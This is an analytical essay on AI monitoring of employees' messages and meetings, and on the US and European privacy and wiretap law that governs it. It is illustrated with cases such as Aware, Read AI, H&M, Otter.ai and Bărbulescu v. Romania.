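Employees expect more privacy in a chat with a colleague than on a call with a customer. In February 2024 the broadcaster CNBC reported that Walmart, Delta, T-Mobile, Chevron and Starbucks were among the customers of Aware, an American firm whose AI analyses messages in programs such as Slack and Teams. Its models rate sentiment and screen for bullying, harassment and other risks. Aware said that its analytics product reported on groups and did not name individuals, though a separate product for legal investigations could name them.

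Companies used the same software for different purposes. Delta told CNBC that it used Aware to follow trends and sentiment as a form of feedback, and to keep legal records. AstraZeneca said it used the investigation product but did not analyse sentiment. The fact that a company uses Aware is therefore weak evidence that it scans staff conversations for mood. CNBC did not establish that any of these companies had punished an employee because of an AI rating.

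Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of such tools, told CNBC that monitoring messages has a "chilling effect" on what people say at work. In a 2023 survey about monitoring in general, cited in an article the institute reproduced, 56% of employees felt anxious about being watched and 43% called it a violation of trust. Measuring a chilling effect at Delta would require comparing what employees wrote before and after they learned of the analysis, and no such comparison is public.

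In 2020, before language models were common at work, Microsoft's new Productivity Score let managers see how often named employees had used email, chat and other Microsoft products over the previous month. Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher, publicised this feature in November, and other critics joined him. On 1 December, Microsoft announced that it would remove names from the product and report only on whole organisations. It also said it would make clearer that the score measured how a company had adopted Microsoft's software rather than how hard anybody worked.

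Microsoft's quick reversal shows that public criticism can change a tool for every customer, which a petition inside one company cannot do. But the reversal was narrow, because Privacy International later found similar figures for individuals elsewhere in Office 365. An employee who read only about the reversal could easily have thought such figures no longer existed.

The best-known Asian case involves software for predicting which employees will resign. In February 2022, Chinese social media users circulated screenshots of software from Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, that appeared to show employees' visits to job sites and the CVs they had sent. Sangfor had applied in 2018 to patent a method for estimating from people's online behaviour how likely they were to leave. An anonymous user claimed to have lost a job after their employer discovered they were looking for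 another one. Some posts linked the software to the question-and-answer site Zhihu, which denied ever installing it. The patent describes what the software was meant to do, but nobody has publicly established that an employer used it to dismiss anyone.

Such predictions are also hard to check, because they can cause the outcome they predict. A manager who is told that an employee is likely to leave may give the next big project to somebody else. If the employee then leaves because of this, the company counts the prediction as correct. The angry reaction online is some evidence that Chinese employees don't simply accept monitoring by their employers, though the people who post about such stories are not representative of Chinese workers.

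### Data that outgrows its purpose

Function creep can happen without AI. At H&M's service centre in Nuremberg, supervisors had friendly talks with staff returning from holiday or sick leave and recorded what they heard, including details of illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. Up to 50 managers could read some of these notes. Hamburg's data protection authority, which fined the company €35.3 million in 2020, said managers combined the notes with performance records to build profiles for employment decisions.

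Employees discovered the extent of these records in October 2019, when a configuration error left the files open to the whole company for several hours. H&M apologised and paid compensation. Meta made a very similar error in 2026, and in both cases the people who had supplied the data learned through an accident how much the company held. H&M's supervisors had to remember what employees confided and type it up themselves, whereas an AI notetaker would produce a fuller record of every such conversation with no extra work.

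Workers' data may even end up outside the company. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes an investigation by three American universities that found some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other details with hundreds of outside firms without clearly disclosing it. An employer may promise in good faith to use recordings only for meeting minutes, but be unable to keep that promise if its supplier uses them for something else.

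### Whether a notetaker made women speak more

The most favourable result from actual use comes from Read AI, which sells a meeting notetaker. *With AI in Meetings, Women Speak Up 9% More Than Men* (2026) analyses 159,870 online and hybrid meetings that the company's customers held over 60 days. Women spoke 9% more than men relative to their numbers, and non-managers spoke nearly as often as managers. The company concludes that AI is redistributing power at work.

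Despite the 9% figure, men may still have done most of the talking. For example, if four people in a ten-person meeting are women, and each speaks for 9% longer than each man, the women's share of the talking time is (4 × 1.09) ÷ (4 × 1.09 + 6), or about 42%. That is slightly more than their 40% share of the participants, but less than half.

A much larger problem is that all the meetings had the notetaker. To measure its effect, Read AI would need to compare them with meetings where similar people talked without it, and the company describes no such meetings. Davis, in *When AI is Listening, Women Speak More*, compares the result with other studies in which women spoke 25% less than men. But those studies covered different people in different meetings and may have measured talk differently, so the contrast could have little to do with AI.

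Teams that choose to use a notetaker may already differ from other teams. Suppose that women speak 20% more than men when a woman runs the meeting and 10% less when a man does, and that the notetaker has no effect on this. If women are more likely to switch it on in the meetings they run, women's share of the talking will still be higher in meetings with a notetaker than in meetings without one.

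| | Meetings run by women | Meetings run by men | Average gap in women's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| With notetaker | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11% |
| Without notetaker | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1% |

A reader comparing the two rows would attribute a gain of 12 percentage points to the notetaker, which caused none of it. The huge number of meetings does not correct this, because more data reduces the error due to chance but not the error from how the meetings were chosen.

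Read AI also guessed each speaker's gender from their first name. Wrong guesses would usually make any real difference between men and women look smaller. But wrong guesses may be more common for some nationalities than others. For example, many Chinese given names do not reveal gender when written in the Latin alphabet. The company does not report results separately by country.

Some of its other findings fit less well with the idea that power was redistributed. Women were 19% more likely than men to stay off camera and muted, and people in the office spoke five times as much as remote colleagues in hybrid meetings. Davis reports that the company and its researchers suspect people are more careful about what they say, and about letting others speak, when they know software is capturing their words. That is plausible, but the same self-consciousness could also stop an engineer from mentioning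 a mistake. Measuring talk time would not reveal that omission, because she could speak for just as long about something safer.

A company could test the claim by randomly deciding whether the notetaker joins each of several hundred recurring meetings. It would need to measure talk time the same way in both groups, perhaps with a timer that stores no words. Asking people anonymously afterwards what they had left unsaid would show whether any extra talk came with less candour.

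### How the cases compare

The table compares the better-documented cases on what employees knew and could do about it.

| Case | Notice to staff | Stated purpose | Scores for individuals | Ability to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's training programme | Announcement in April 2026 | Training AI | None announced, but the plaintiffs allege scoring from similar data | None at first, then short pauses or a request for exemption |
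| Co-op Legal Services | Staff know about it | Quality and coaching | Yes, pass or fail | None reported |
| Burger King | Public announcement | Coaching | Not for particular phrases, according to the company | None reported |
| Aware's customers | Depends on the employer | Feedback, safety and legal records | Not in the analytics product | Depends on the employer |
| Microsoft's score in 2020 | Depended on the employer | Measuring use of software | Yes, until Microsoft removed names | Depended on the employer |
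| H&M in Nuremberg | Staff learned the extent by accident | Welcoming people back | Profiles of individuals | Little, since staff did not know the extent |
| AEON | Staff use it openly | Training in service | Yes | None reported |

Telling employees about monitoring did not ensure that they accepted it. Meta told its employees what it would log and why, and they organised a petition. H&M's staff stayed quiet for years because they did not know how much their managers were writing down. Counting complaints would therefore make secret monitoring look more acceptable than disclosed monitoring until employees found out about it. Benjamin Granger, the Qualtrics psychologist, warns that trust lost this way can take years to rebuild, and advises employers to show that they act on ordinary surveys before they analyse messages, according to Human Resources Director.

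Employees can also strongly resist monitoring that does not score them individually. Meta said it would use its logs only to train AI, yet the programme drew the largest organised protest of these cases. With layoffs approaching, some employees may not have believed the company. Others objected to helping build their own replacement, a motive that experiments with theme parks and imaginary call centres could not have revealed.

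Employees' ability to refuse monitoring changed least. Meta made only a small concession, and its promise to make any revived programme optional is the only case in the table of an employer offering a general choice. Participation in a voluntary programme would be better evidence of acceptance than any poll, provided managers could not see who had declined.

Critics sided with employees in Germany, Britain, China, Japan and the United States, but the objections went through different channels. Meta's staff petitioned and then went to court. Co-op's critics went to a newspaper and a union, Chinese workers went to social media, and the German and Hungarian cases ended with a regulator. Local law and institutions explain these differences at least as well as culture does, because people complain where someone has the power to respond.

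### Why failures dominate the reports

A company that turns on an AI notetaker, agrees sensible rules with its staff and hears no complaints will not appear in the news. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a group that helps employees organise, told the Associated Press that many employers use monitoring tools openly and involve employee boards in reviewing them. Her remark is some evidence, since she campaigns for workers and has no reason to flatter employers, but she gave no figures.

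Selective reporting can make failures look far more common than they are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 deployments go badly, and that journalists or regulators report half of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. The public would hear about 25 failures and nine or ten successes, so failures would make up about 72% of reported cases but only 5% of all deployments.

Some failures also stay hidden. An employee cannot complain about a score she has never seen, and if she does find evidence, confidential arbitration can keep it from everyone else. Vendors also skew the record by publishing their best results. Reported cases therefore show what can go wrong and how employers respond, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

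Comparisons between regions are even less reliable, because cases are easier to find in some regions than in others. American court filings are in English and often public within a day, and European regulators publish large fines, but much of what is known about Chinese workplaces comes from screenshots that an employer can deny and an employee may be afraid to confirm. A shortage of Asian cases in English therefore doesn't show that Asian employees object less.

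## Consent and privacy law in the United States

No single American law governs AI monitoring of communication. Judges mostly apply statutes written for telephone taps, and much depends on whether the employer reads a stored message or captures a conversation as it happens. An employer can usually search stored email without asking anyone, but may need the agreement of everyone present to record a meeting.

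### Messages on the employer's own system

The Californian case Bourke v. Nissan is an early example of how little protection stored messages have. In June 1990 an employee demonstrating email at a training session happened to open a personal, sexual message from her colleague Bonita Bourke. Managers then read more messages by Bourke and a co-worker, Rhonda Hall, and warned both for private use of company computers. After the two women complained that this invaded their privacy, Nissan dismissed Hall and gave Bourke a final warning.

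Two Nissan employees sued the company for reading their messages and lost. In 1993 an appeal court held that neither could reasonably expect privacy, because both had signed a form limiting the computers to company business and had known for months that other people sometimes read messages. The state's wiretap law did not help them either, because Nissan owned the system and had printed the messages from storage instead of intercepting them in transit. The court did not publish the opinion as a precedent, but federal law often leads to the same result. The main federal statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. Its broad exceptions let employers monitor communications on their own devices and systems, according to Adem, Mitchell and Pontious in *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring*.

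Government employees also have constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, though it adds little when the employer has a clear monitoring policy. In City of Ontario v. Quon (2010), the Supreme Court allowed a city to read text messages on pagers it had issued, because the search had a legitimate work purpose and the city had warned staff that it might do so.

Employees have more protection when a company's policy is vague. In Stengart v. Loving Care, New Jersey's highest court held in 2010 that an employee could expect privacy in emails to her lawyer, even though she had used a company laptop. According to Adem and colleagues, the judges would not treat an unclear policy as real consent. This gives employers a legal reason to warn staff in the broadest possible terms. Employees learn little from such a warning about what the company does read, but it still weakens any claim they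 might bring.

AI makes this freedom more valuable to employers. Nissan's managers read Bourke's messages because a colleague had found one by chance, whereas compliance software can check every chat within the hour. Adem and colleagues argue that such continuous monitoring differs in kind from older supervision. But courts still mainly ask whether the employer gave notice, had a legitimate purpose and kept the search proportionate.

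### Live conversations

Federal law is stricter about interception, which means capturing a communication in transit. But it requires only one participant's consent, so a manager may record her own video call without telling the others. Someone outside the call may record it only if a participant agrees.

Employers also have a limited exception for monitoring in the ordinary course of business. In Watkins v. L.M. Berry (1983), a supervisor listened while a saleswoman told a friend about a job interview at another company. The company had told staff that it monitored sales calls. A federal appeals court held that consent to this policy did not cover personal calls, and that a supervisor could listen to a call only long enough to find out whether it was personal. An AI notetaker normally keeps transcribing when a conversation turns personal, whereas a supervisor can hang up.

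California is one of roughly a dozen states that require some form of all-party consent. Section 631 of its penal code bars outsiders from tapping a conversation or learning its contents in transit unless everyone agrees. Section 632 bars anybody, including a participant, from recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. A conversation is confidential if someone in it reasonably expects that nobody is listening in or recording. People who know about a recorder and keep talking have usually given legal consent.

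Under federal law, one party's consent does not make it lawful to intercept a communication "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act" (a tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue). A simple example is a caller who records a conversation to blackmail the other person.

Courts disagree about how much further this crime-tort exception reaches. Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026) describes a suit against a healthcare network in which the judge required a wrong that was "separate and secondary" to acquiring the information. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Courts Expand ECPA Wiretapping Liability Through Crime-Tort Exception* describes two suits against data brokers in which a judge in California let the exception override consent.

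Both positions have some logic. If secret recording were itself the tort, the exception would leave little of one-party consent in states that ban secret recording. But a company that records people and then uses their words for profit has arguably done two separate things. The plaintiffs suing Otter.ai rely on this second argument. They say Otter recorded people in order to take and use their conversations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers*.

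### The Otter.ai ruling

A federal court in California combined four class actions that plaintiffs brought against Otter.ai in 2025. One plaintiff, Justin Brewer, had no Otter account but attended a Zoom meeting on 24 February 2025 at which somebody else used Otter's notetaker. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc*, his lawyers (Wilson, Connors, Tipton and colleagues, 2025) allege that the notetaker asks only the host for permission, if it asks anyone, and that nobody else can turn it off. They also allege that advance email notices to participants are off by default and that Otter trains its models on the recordings and transcripts.

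Otter asks account holders in its privacy policy to make sure they have permission from colleagues and friends, and says it removes identifying details from audio before training on it. The plaintiffs doubt that removing these details guarantees anonymity, as Allyn (2025) reported for NPR. They allege in their combined complaint that Otter also captures screenshots and creates voiceprints to recognise speakers across meetings, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). They also say that it recorded job interviews and medical consultations even after participants had tried to disable it, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US privacy claims against Otter.ai* (2026).

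Otter asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it only provides a service to the host, who may lawfully record, and that the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete injury. The first argument has some force, since nobody would sue the maker of a tape recorder over a customer's recording, but Otter, unlike that maker, receives a copy of the conversation.

Judge Eumi Lee ruled on 13 August 2026. She held that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an injury from the recording, transcription and retention of their conversations, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). The table, based on O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, gives her decision on each main group of claims.

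| Claim | Decision |
|---|---|
| Federal wiretap law | Proceeds, because the crime-tort argument is plausible |
| Core California wiretap claim | Proceeds for every Californian plaintiff |
| Illinois law on voiceprints | Proceeds |
| Federal and Californian laws on computer access | Dismissed, because the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of loss these laws require |
| Invasion of privacy | Proceeds only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider |

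Plaintiffs who had merely called their conversations "sensitive" had not given enough detail. The judge allowed them to amend most of the dismissed claims.

Her order decides only which claims may go forward. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' account is true and ask whether it would amount to a violation. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, so they could pursue the argument. Otter can still dispute the facts. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling when it says the court found that Otter had acted as an eavesdropper. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* warned that the wiretapping issue could take years to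 resolve if either side appeals.

### When a vendor becomes an eavesdropper

California judges disagree about what makes a software company an outsider to a conversation. The dispute goes back to two telephone cases. In Rogers v. Ulrich (1975), a man who recorded his own call and played it to others did not break section 631, because the other person on the call knew he was listening. In Ribas v. Clark (1985), a woman asked someone to listen in secretly on her call with her former husband. California's highest court held that this could break the law, because the listener was an "unannounced second auditor".

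Some judges treat recording software like a tape recorder used by the vendor's customer. In Graham v. Noom (2021), the vendor FullStory recorded visitors' clicks and typing for a website's owner. The judge treated FullStory as an extension of the owner because nobody had alleged that FullStory used the data itself. Other judges treat a vendor as a secret listener if it is capable of using what it captures, whether or not it does so.

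*Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), decided by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, explains the reasoning behind the capability test. A customer had ordered from a Domino's restaurant by telephone without knowing that another company's AI was taking the call. One clause of Section 631 penalises learning the contents of a conversation, and another penalises using them. If a vendor were liable for learning the contents only when it also used them, the clause about use would be redundant. The listener's plans did not matter in *Ribas* either. The judge adopted the capability test, as did another judge in *Valencia v. Invoca* that November, according to *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026).

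| What the vendor does with recordings | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Uses them for its own products | Outsider | Outsider |
| Could use them but does not | Customer's tool | Outsider |
| Cannot use them | Customer's tool | Customer's tool |

The two tests give different results only for a vendor that could use recordings but doesn't. The plaintiffs in Taylor, Valencia and Otter all alleged actual use, so their claims could probably have continued under either test. The choice of test matters more to a vendor that stores meetings on its own servers and promises never to train on them. A fair objection to the capability test is that almost any cloud company could misuse what it stores. An argument for the test is that a person in a meeting cannot check what the company does with the recording afterwards.

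An employer could avoid much of this dispute by running the software itself, as the automotive researchers did when they transcribed meetings on local machines, but it would still need consent to record. An employer that uses an outside vendor could also become a defendant, because Section 631 covers anyone who helps an outsider eavesdrop.

### Unseen recorders, voiceprints and built-in AI

Granola's recorder runs unseen on one user's computer, unlike Otter's notetaker, which is visible. In Chamberlain v. Granola, filed on 30 July 2026, a Florida woman who had never used the product alleges that it captured her conversations. Her lawyers quote Granola's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." According to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), Granola can notify people with a chat message and a video watermark, but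 both are off by default.

Granola states that it does not save audio, but live transcription can count as interception even if the company deletes the sound immediately. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that, on some plans, Granola also uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. Other participants cannot opt out because they have no account.

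The secrecy strengthens the claim that nobody else consented, but does not by itself defeat one-party consent. Barnes & Thornburg thought the federal claim was vulnerable because the appeals court for the western states requires a purpose beyond the interception itself. The Otter ruling came the day after the firm wrote this, and it makes Granola's position look weaker. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026), in *The Wave Continues to Build*, describe the case as extending wiretap claims from customer calls into the workplace.

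Fireflies, another notetaker company, faces suits over voiceprints. Katelin Cruz attended a nonprofit group's online meeting in November 2025 and sued in Illinois a month later. She alleges that Fireflies made a voiceprint of her although she had no account and had signed nothing. Illinois law requires a company that collects voiceprints to tell people in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and to get a written release. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the voiceprints, as Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* explains. A banner saying that a meeting is being recorded would not meet these requirements.

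The reach of the Illinois law depends on what counts as a voiceprint. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a federal judge in California refused to end Delgado v. Meta, a case over voice data that could identify people, even if the company had never used it to identify anyone. Speaker attribution usually relies on numerical voice profiles. If those count as voiceprints, a notetaker could need written releases in Illinois even if it never identifies speakers by name.

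Courts have been less receptive to some other claims. The plaintiffs in Thele v. Google allege that Google turned on Gemini, its AI assistant, by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, and that it analysed their private communications. In July 2026 the judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown standing, the concrete injury that a federal lawsuit requires. They had alleged that Gemini could reach sensitive information but had not identified any that it had reached, according to Bleicher and Landis. The plaintiffs also couldn't seek an order against the features, because they could turn the features off themselves. They have since amended their complaint.

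The judge's objection in Thele is hard for employees to overcome, because they rarely know what software has analysed. A transcript gives employees evidence that they were recorded, but they may have no evidence that an assistant searched their mailbox. Employees may also be unable to turn off a feature that the company's administrator controls, which could weaken the argument that users can turn it off.

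In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled against Megan Lisota, who had telephoned her dental clinic, where software from the telephone company RingCentral transcribed and analysed calls and rated callers' emotional tone. The judge compared the alleged injury to eavesdropping and found it concrete enough to give Lisota standing. But federal law exempts a communications provider acting in the ordinary course of its business. The judge held that listening to and analysing calls were part of providing the "AI-powered" telephone service RingCentral sold, and that training its algorithms on the calls was at least incidental to providing it.

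Otter and RingCentral both allegedly trained software on people's conversations, but only Otter still has to defend itself in court. The main difference may be that RingCentral carries the calls it analyses, while Otter joins meetings on another company's platform. Lisota also sued RingCentral only under federal law, where the exemption applies. The judge dismissed her claim in January 2026 but left her free to amend it. The ruling may let a provider widen its exemption by advertising more AI, and Zoom or Microsoft could try the same defence for transcription built into their meeting platforms. However, another court could disagree with the judge's reasoning.

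### One meeting in three states

A manager in New York might use AI to record a video meeting with an engineer in California and a designer in Illinois. New York requires only one participant's consent. Illinois bans secretly recording a private conversation without everyone's consent, and it also has rules on voiceprints.

| Law | Unseen recorder | Announced notetaker, and everyone stays |
|---|---|---|
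| Federal | Lawful unless the purpose is a crime or tort | Lawful |
| New York | Lawful | Lawful |
| California | Probably unlawful if the talk is confidential | Probably lawful |
| Illinois, recording | Probably unlawful if the talk is private | Probably lawful |
| Illinois, voiceprints | Needs a written release | Needs a written release |

The manager cannot safely rely on New York's law just because she is in New York. In Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney (2006), brokers in Georgia, a one-party state, had recorded calls with Californian clients. California's highest court applied Californian law, but it refused to award damages for the past recordings because the firm could reasonably have relied on Georgia's rule. A company that records across state lines today would find it harder to make that argument, because the ruling has been public since 2006.

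The voiceprint rule applies only if the software makes voiceprints, and a court might consider how much of the conduct took place in Illinois. If the rule applies, telling the designer about the recording does not satisfy it.

Californian law allows damages of at least $5,000 per violation without proof of harm, according to the National Law Review. If the manager secretly recorded ten weekly meetings and a court counted each as a violation, the engineer could claim $50,000. The simplest policy for the company is to follow the strictest state's rules for everyone. It would announce the recorder, ask each person for consent, and either turn off voice recognition or get signed releases. This would give the manager's colleagues in New York more protection than their state requires.

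### Notice, working conditions and new bills

Some states require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor email, telephone or internet use to give new employees written notice, get their acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. Fines start at $500, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule. Connecticut also requires written notice in advance. Delaware employers must either give notice each day an employee uses the company's email or internet, or give a single notice that the employee acknowledges.

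These laws require employers to inform staff but not to get their agreement. An employee who signs the acknowledgement confirms only that she has read the notice. A general notice that the company monitors electronic communications may also leave her unaware that a language model summarises her chats.

Under the federal National Labor Relations Act of 1935, most private-sector employees may discuss pay and working conditions with each other, whether or not they have a union. The act does not cover managers or government staff. Employers may not punish covered employees for these discussions, or spy or appear to spy on their organising. A search of chat for the word "union" would therefore be risky for an employer. Passive listening can create a similar problem by accident, because software that searches for complaints about workload may identify the employees who are planning to raise them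 together.

In an October 2022 memo, Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, urged the board to presume that monitoring was unlawful if, taken as a whole, it would tend to discourage activity the act protects. Under her proposal, an employer could defend the monitoring by showing a genuine need for it. Her acting successor withdrew the memo in February 2025. The act did not change, but employees lost a prosecutor who wanted to apply it to new technology.

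State legislators have proposed more specific rules, with mixed success. In 2025 California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, saying its restrictions were too broad. Another California bill that year would have required advance notice of workplace surveillance tools and banned those that infer emotions, but it did not become law in 2025. Washington State passed a narrower measure, which bars employers from requiring staff to get microchip implants. It took effect in June 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green. Few employers planned to implant microchips, so this ban was much easier to pass than limits on software many companies already use.

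### Consent when refusal may cost a job

Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for almost any lawful reason. An engineer who refuses to join recorded meetings may have no legal protection if her manager decides she is not doing her job. If she instead stays on a recorded call, the law will probably treat that as consent.

Illinois goes further in the employer's favour. Its biometric law, one of the strictest in the country, defines a written release at work as one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment", so an employer can satisfy the law by making the signature compulsory. Epstein Becker Green doubts that such consent is always voluntary, since people may stay silent to avoid disrupting a meeting, especially when others there have power over them. European regulators share this doubt.

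Still, consent rules are useful even when employees cannot realistically refuse. An employer that must ask for consent has to reveal that it is recording, so employees can at least choose their words or discuss private matters elsewhere. The rules also give people outside the company, such as customers and job applicants, a better chance to refuse. Consent to one kind of monitoring does not always cover another, as the saleswoman's case established.

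Stricter rules on recording can also deprive employees of evidence. Lindsay Waninger, a scientist at a New Jersey engineering firm, lost her job in an online meeting in February 2025. Fireflies recorded the meeting and sent her a transcript that included what her colleagues said after she left. One of them hoped her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man", according to Clifford Chance. Without the transcript, she might never have known about the remark. She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. Parker Poe's *Your AI Notetaker Is Still Listening* (2026) presents the case as a warning to employers about using notetakers when dismissing people. In an all-party state, an employee who secretly recorded such a conversation could be breaking the law.

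Employees can refuse monitoring more safely as a group. The National Labor Relations Board held in 1997 that an employer had to bargain with its employees' union before installing hidden cameras, and a union could make a similar argument about AI notetakers. But only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union. Most of the others have to negotiate alone, and their employer may refuse to negotiate.

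American law also regulates how an employer obtains a recording much more than how it uses a lawful one. The engineer whose admission of a mistake reappeared in her performance review knew that the notetaker was running, so wiretap law would probably not help her. Asking for her consent again at the next meeting would change little if she felt unable to refuse, but a rule against using meeting transcripts in performance reviews would still protect her.

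## Employee privacy law in Europe and Asia

American law on recording mostly concerns whether anyone agreed to it, while European data protection law also covers what the employer does with the recording afterwards. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, a transcript, a talk-time score or a log of who emailed whom is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person. The employer needs a legal basis for each use of that data, and an employee's consent is usually a weak one.

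### Why consent seldom works under the GDPR

Consent is one of six legal bases in the GDPR. It must be free, specific and informed, and a person can withdraw it at any time. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in its 2020 guidelines that employers should not rely on consent for most uses of staff data, because employees can rarely refuse their employer without fearing the consequences.

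The board allows exceptions when employees can refuse without consequences. Its example is a film crew recording in one part of an office while anyone who doesn't want to appear can sit elsewhere for the day. An AI notetaker could qualify if one anonymous objection were enough to keep it out of a meeting, but few companies allow this. Withdrawing consent is also a problem, because an engineer who changes her mind a month later would be asking the company to remove her words from a summary that also covers her colleagues' replies.

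In Social Europe's *AI Note-Takers at Work* (2026), Aida Ponce Del Castillo of the European Trade Union Institute applies these rules to Otter.ai, which leaves it to the account holder to get everyone else's permission. She argues that one participant cannot consent for the others, and that a silent notetaker also breaks the duty to inform people. Meetings often touch on illness or union business, which the GDPR protects more strictly. She goes a little further than the regulators by treating employee consent as simply invalid, yet she advises companies to get explicit consent from every participant. Getting consent is still courteous, and criminal law in some countries requires it, but it does not give the employer a secure legal basis under the GDPR.

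Most private employers rely instead on their "legitimate interests", which involves three questions. Suppose a company wants to transcribe its design reviews.

- **Purpose:** what is the transcript for? "So that the team can trace why it chose a part" is specific enough. "To improve the business" is not.
- **Necessity:** would something less intrusive do? If typed minutes would serve as well, the company should not keep a full transcript.
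- **Balance:** do the employees' interests outweigh the company's? Short storage and limited access help the company here, while a searchable archive open to every manager counts against it.

The company must also tell employees what data it collects, why, how long it keeps the data and who receives it. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for employees, the company must assess that risk in writing before the monitoring starts.

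These rules would help the engineer whose admission of a mistake appeared in her performance review. An employer reusing data for a new purpose generally has to show that this purpose is compatible with the original one. This depends on the link between the two purposes, the setting in which the employer collected the data and the consequences for the person. The requirement is close to Nissenbaum's theory that information should follow the norms of its original setting. Using technical minutes to lower somebody's rating would probably fail it, unless the company had announced that use from the start and could justify it. The engineer could also demand a copy of the data the company holds about her, including the record of her colleagues fixing the fault.

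The GDPR also restricts decisions made by software alone when they have serious effects. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit score could itself be such a decision if lenders relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a company could not avoid the rule by having a manager approve dismissals from a list of engagement scores without really examining them.

### Bărbulescu v. Romania

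The leading European case on workplace messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), which began before the GDPR. The European Court of Human Rights decided it under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. The Convention binds 46 countries, including Britain.

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company's rules, which he had signed, banned personal use of its computers but did not mention monitoring. In early July 2007 the company circulated a notice that a colleague had lost her job partly for private use of the internet and telephone. It included the warning "Your misconduct will be carefully monitored and punished!"

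From 5 to 13 July the company recorded his messages as he sent them. At 4.30 p.m. on 13 July it showed him charts of his internet use and asked for an explanation. He replied that he had used Messenger only for work. Fifty minutes later it showed him 45 pages of his messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. The company dismissed him on 1 August.

The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. One court reasoned that after his denial, reading the messages was the only way to check whether he was telling the truth. In January 2016 a chamber of the European court also ruled against him, by six votes to one. The court's Grand Chamber reversed that ruling in September 2017 by eleven votes to six, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017). Many summaries of the case still describe the 2016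 result.

The Grand Chamber questioned how much privacy Bărbulescu could expect under such strict rules, but held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". It then listed six factors that national courts should weigh. The table shows how they apply to his case and to a hypothetical company that transcribes every meeting.

| Factor | Bărbulescu's employer | A company that transcribes every meeting |
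|---|---|---|
| Clear notice in advance | He signed the notice between 3 and 13 July, and it did not warn him that the company might read his messages | A banner announces the recording but may not mention later uses |
| Extent of the intrusion | All messages for over a week, content included | All speech, with no end date |
| Legitimate reasons | Only theoretical risks, such as damage to computers | Minutes are a good reason, general curiosity is not |
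| Less intrusive means | The Romanian courts did not examine this properly | Written minutes, or recording only some meetings |
| Consequences and use | Dismissal | Depends on whether managers use transcripts in reviews |
| Safeguards | None against reading content without warning | Limits on access, a pause button, deletion |

Under the first factor, a warning counts as prior notice only if it comes before the monitoring starts, so a company that turns on message scanning on Monday and tells its staff on Friday would not meet it. Bărbulescu may have signed the notice after the recording began, and the Romanian courts never checked the date. An employer also needs a stronger reason to read messages than to count them.

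After Bărbulescu, an employer with a lawful policy and well-informed staff can still lose if its monitoring is disproportionate, whereas in the United States a broad warning usually settles the matter in the employer's favour. Ropes & Gray's *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017) contrasts Bărbulescu with Copland v. United Kingdom, in which the British state lost because it had no law at the time regulating a college's monitoring of an employee's calls, email and internet use.

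The factors guide a judgement and are not a checklist. In López Ribalda v. Spain (2019), the same court accepted ten days of hidden filming at a supermarket, without specific notice, because the manager reasonably suspected serious theft and the cameras covered only the area around the tills. A tool that records everyone in case it captures misconduct has neither a prior suspicion nor a narrow scope to justify it.

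### German works councils and secret recordings

In Germany, a works council, which is an elected body of employees, can block monitoring software before it is introduced. The Works Constitution Act requires the council's agreement before an employer introduces technical devices "designed" to monitor behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read this to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An AI notetaker that attributes speech to named people would normally qualify, even if the company only wants minutes.

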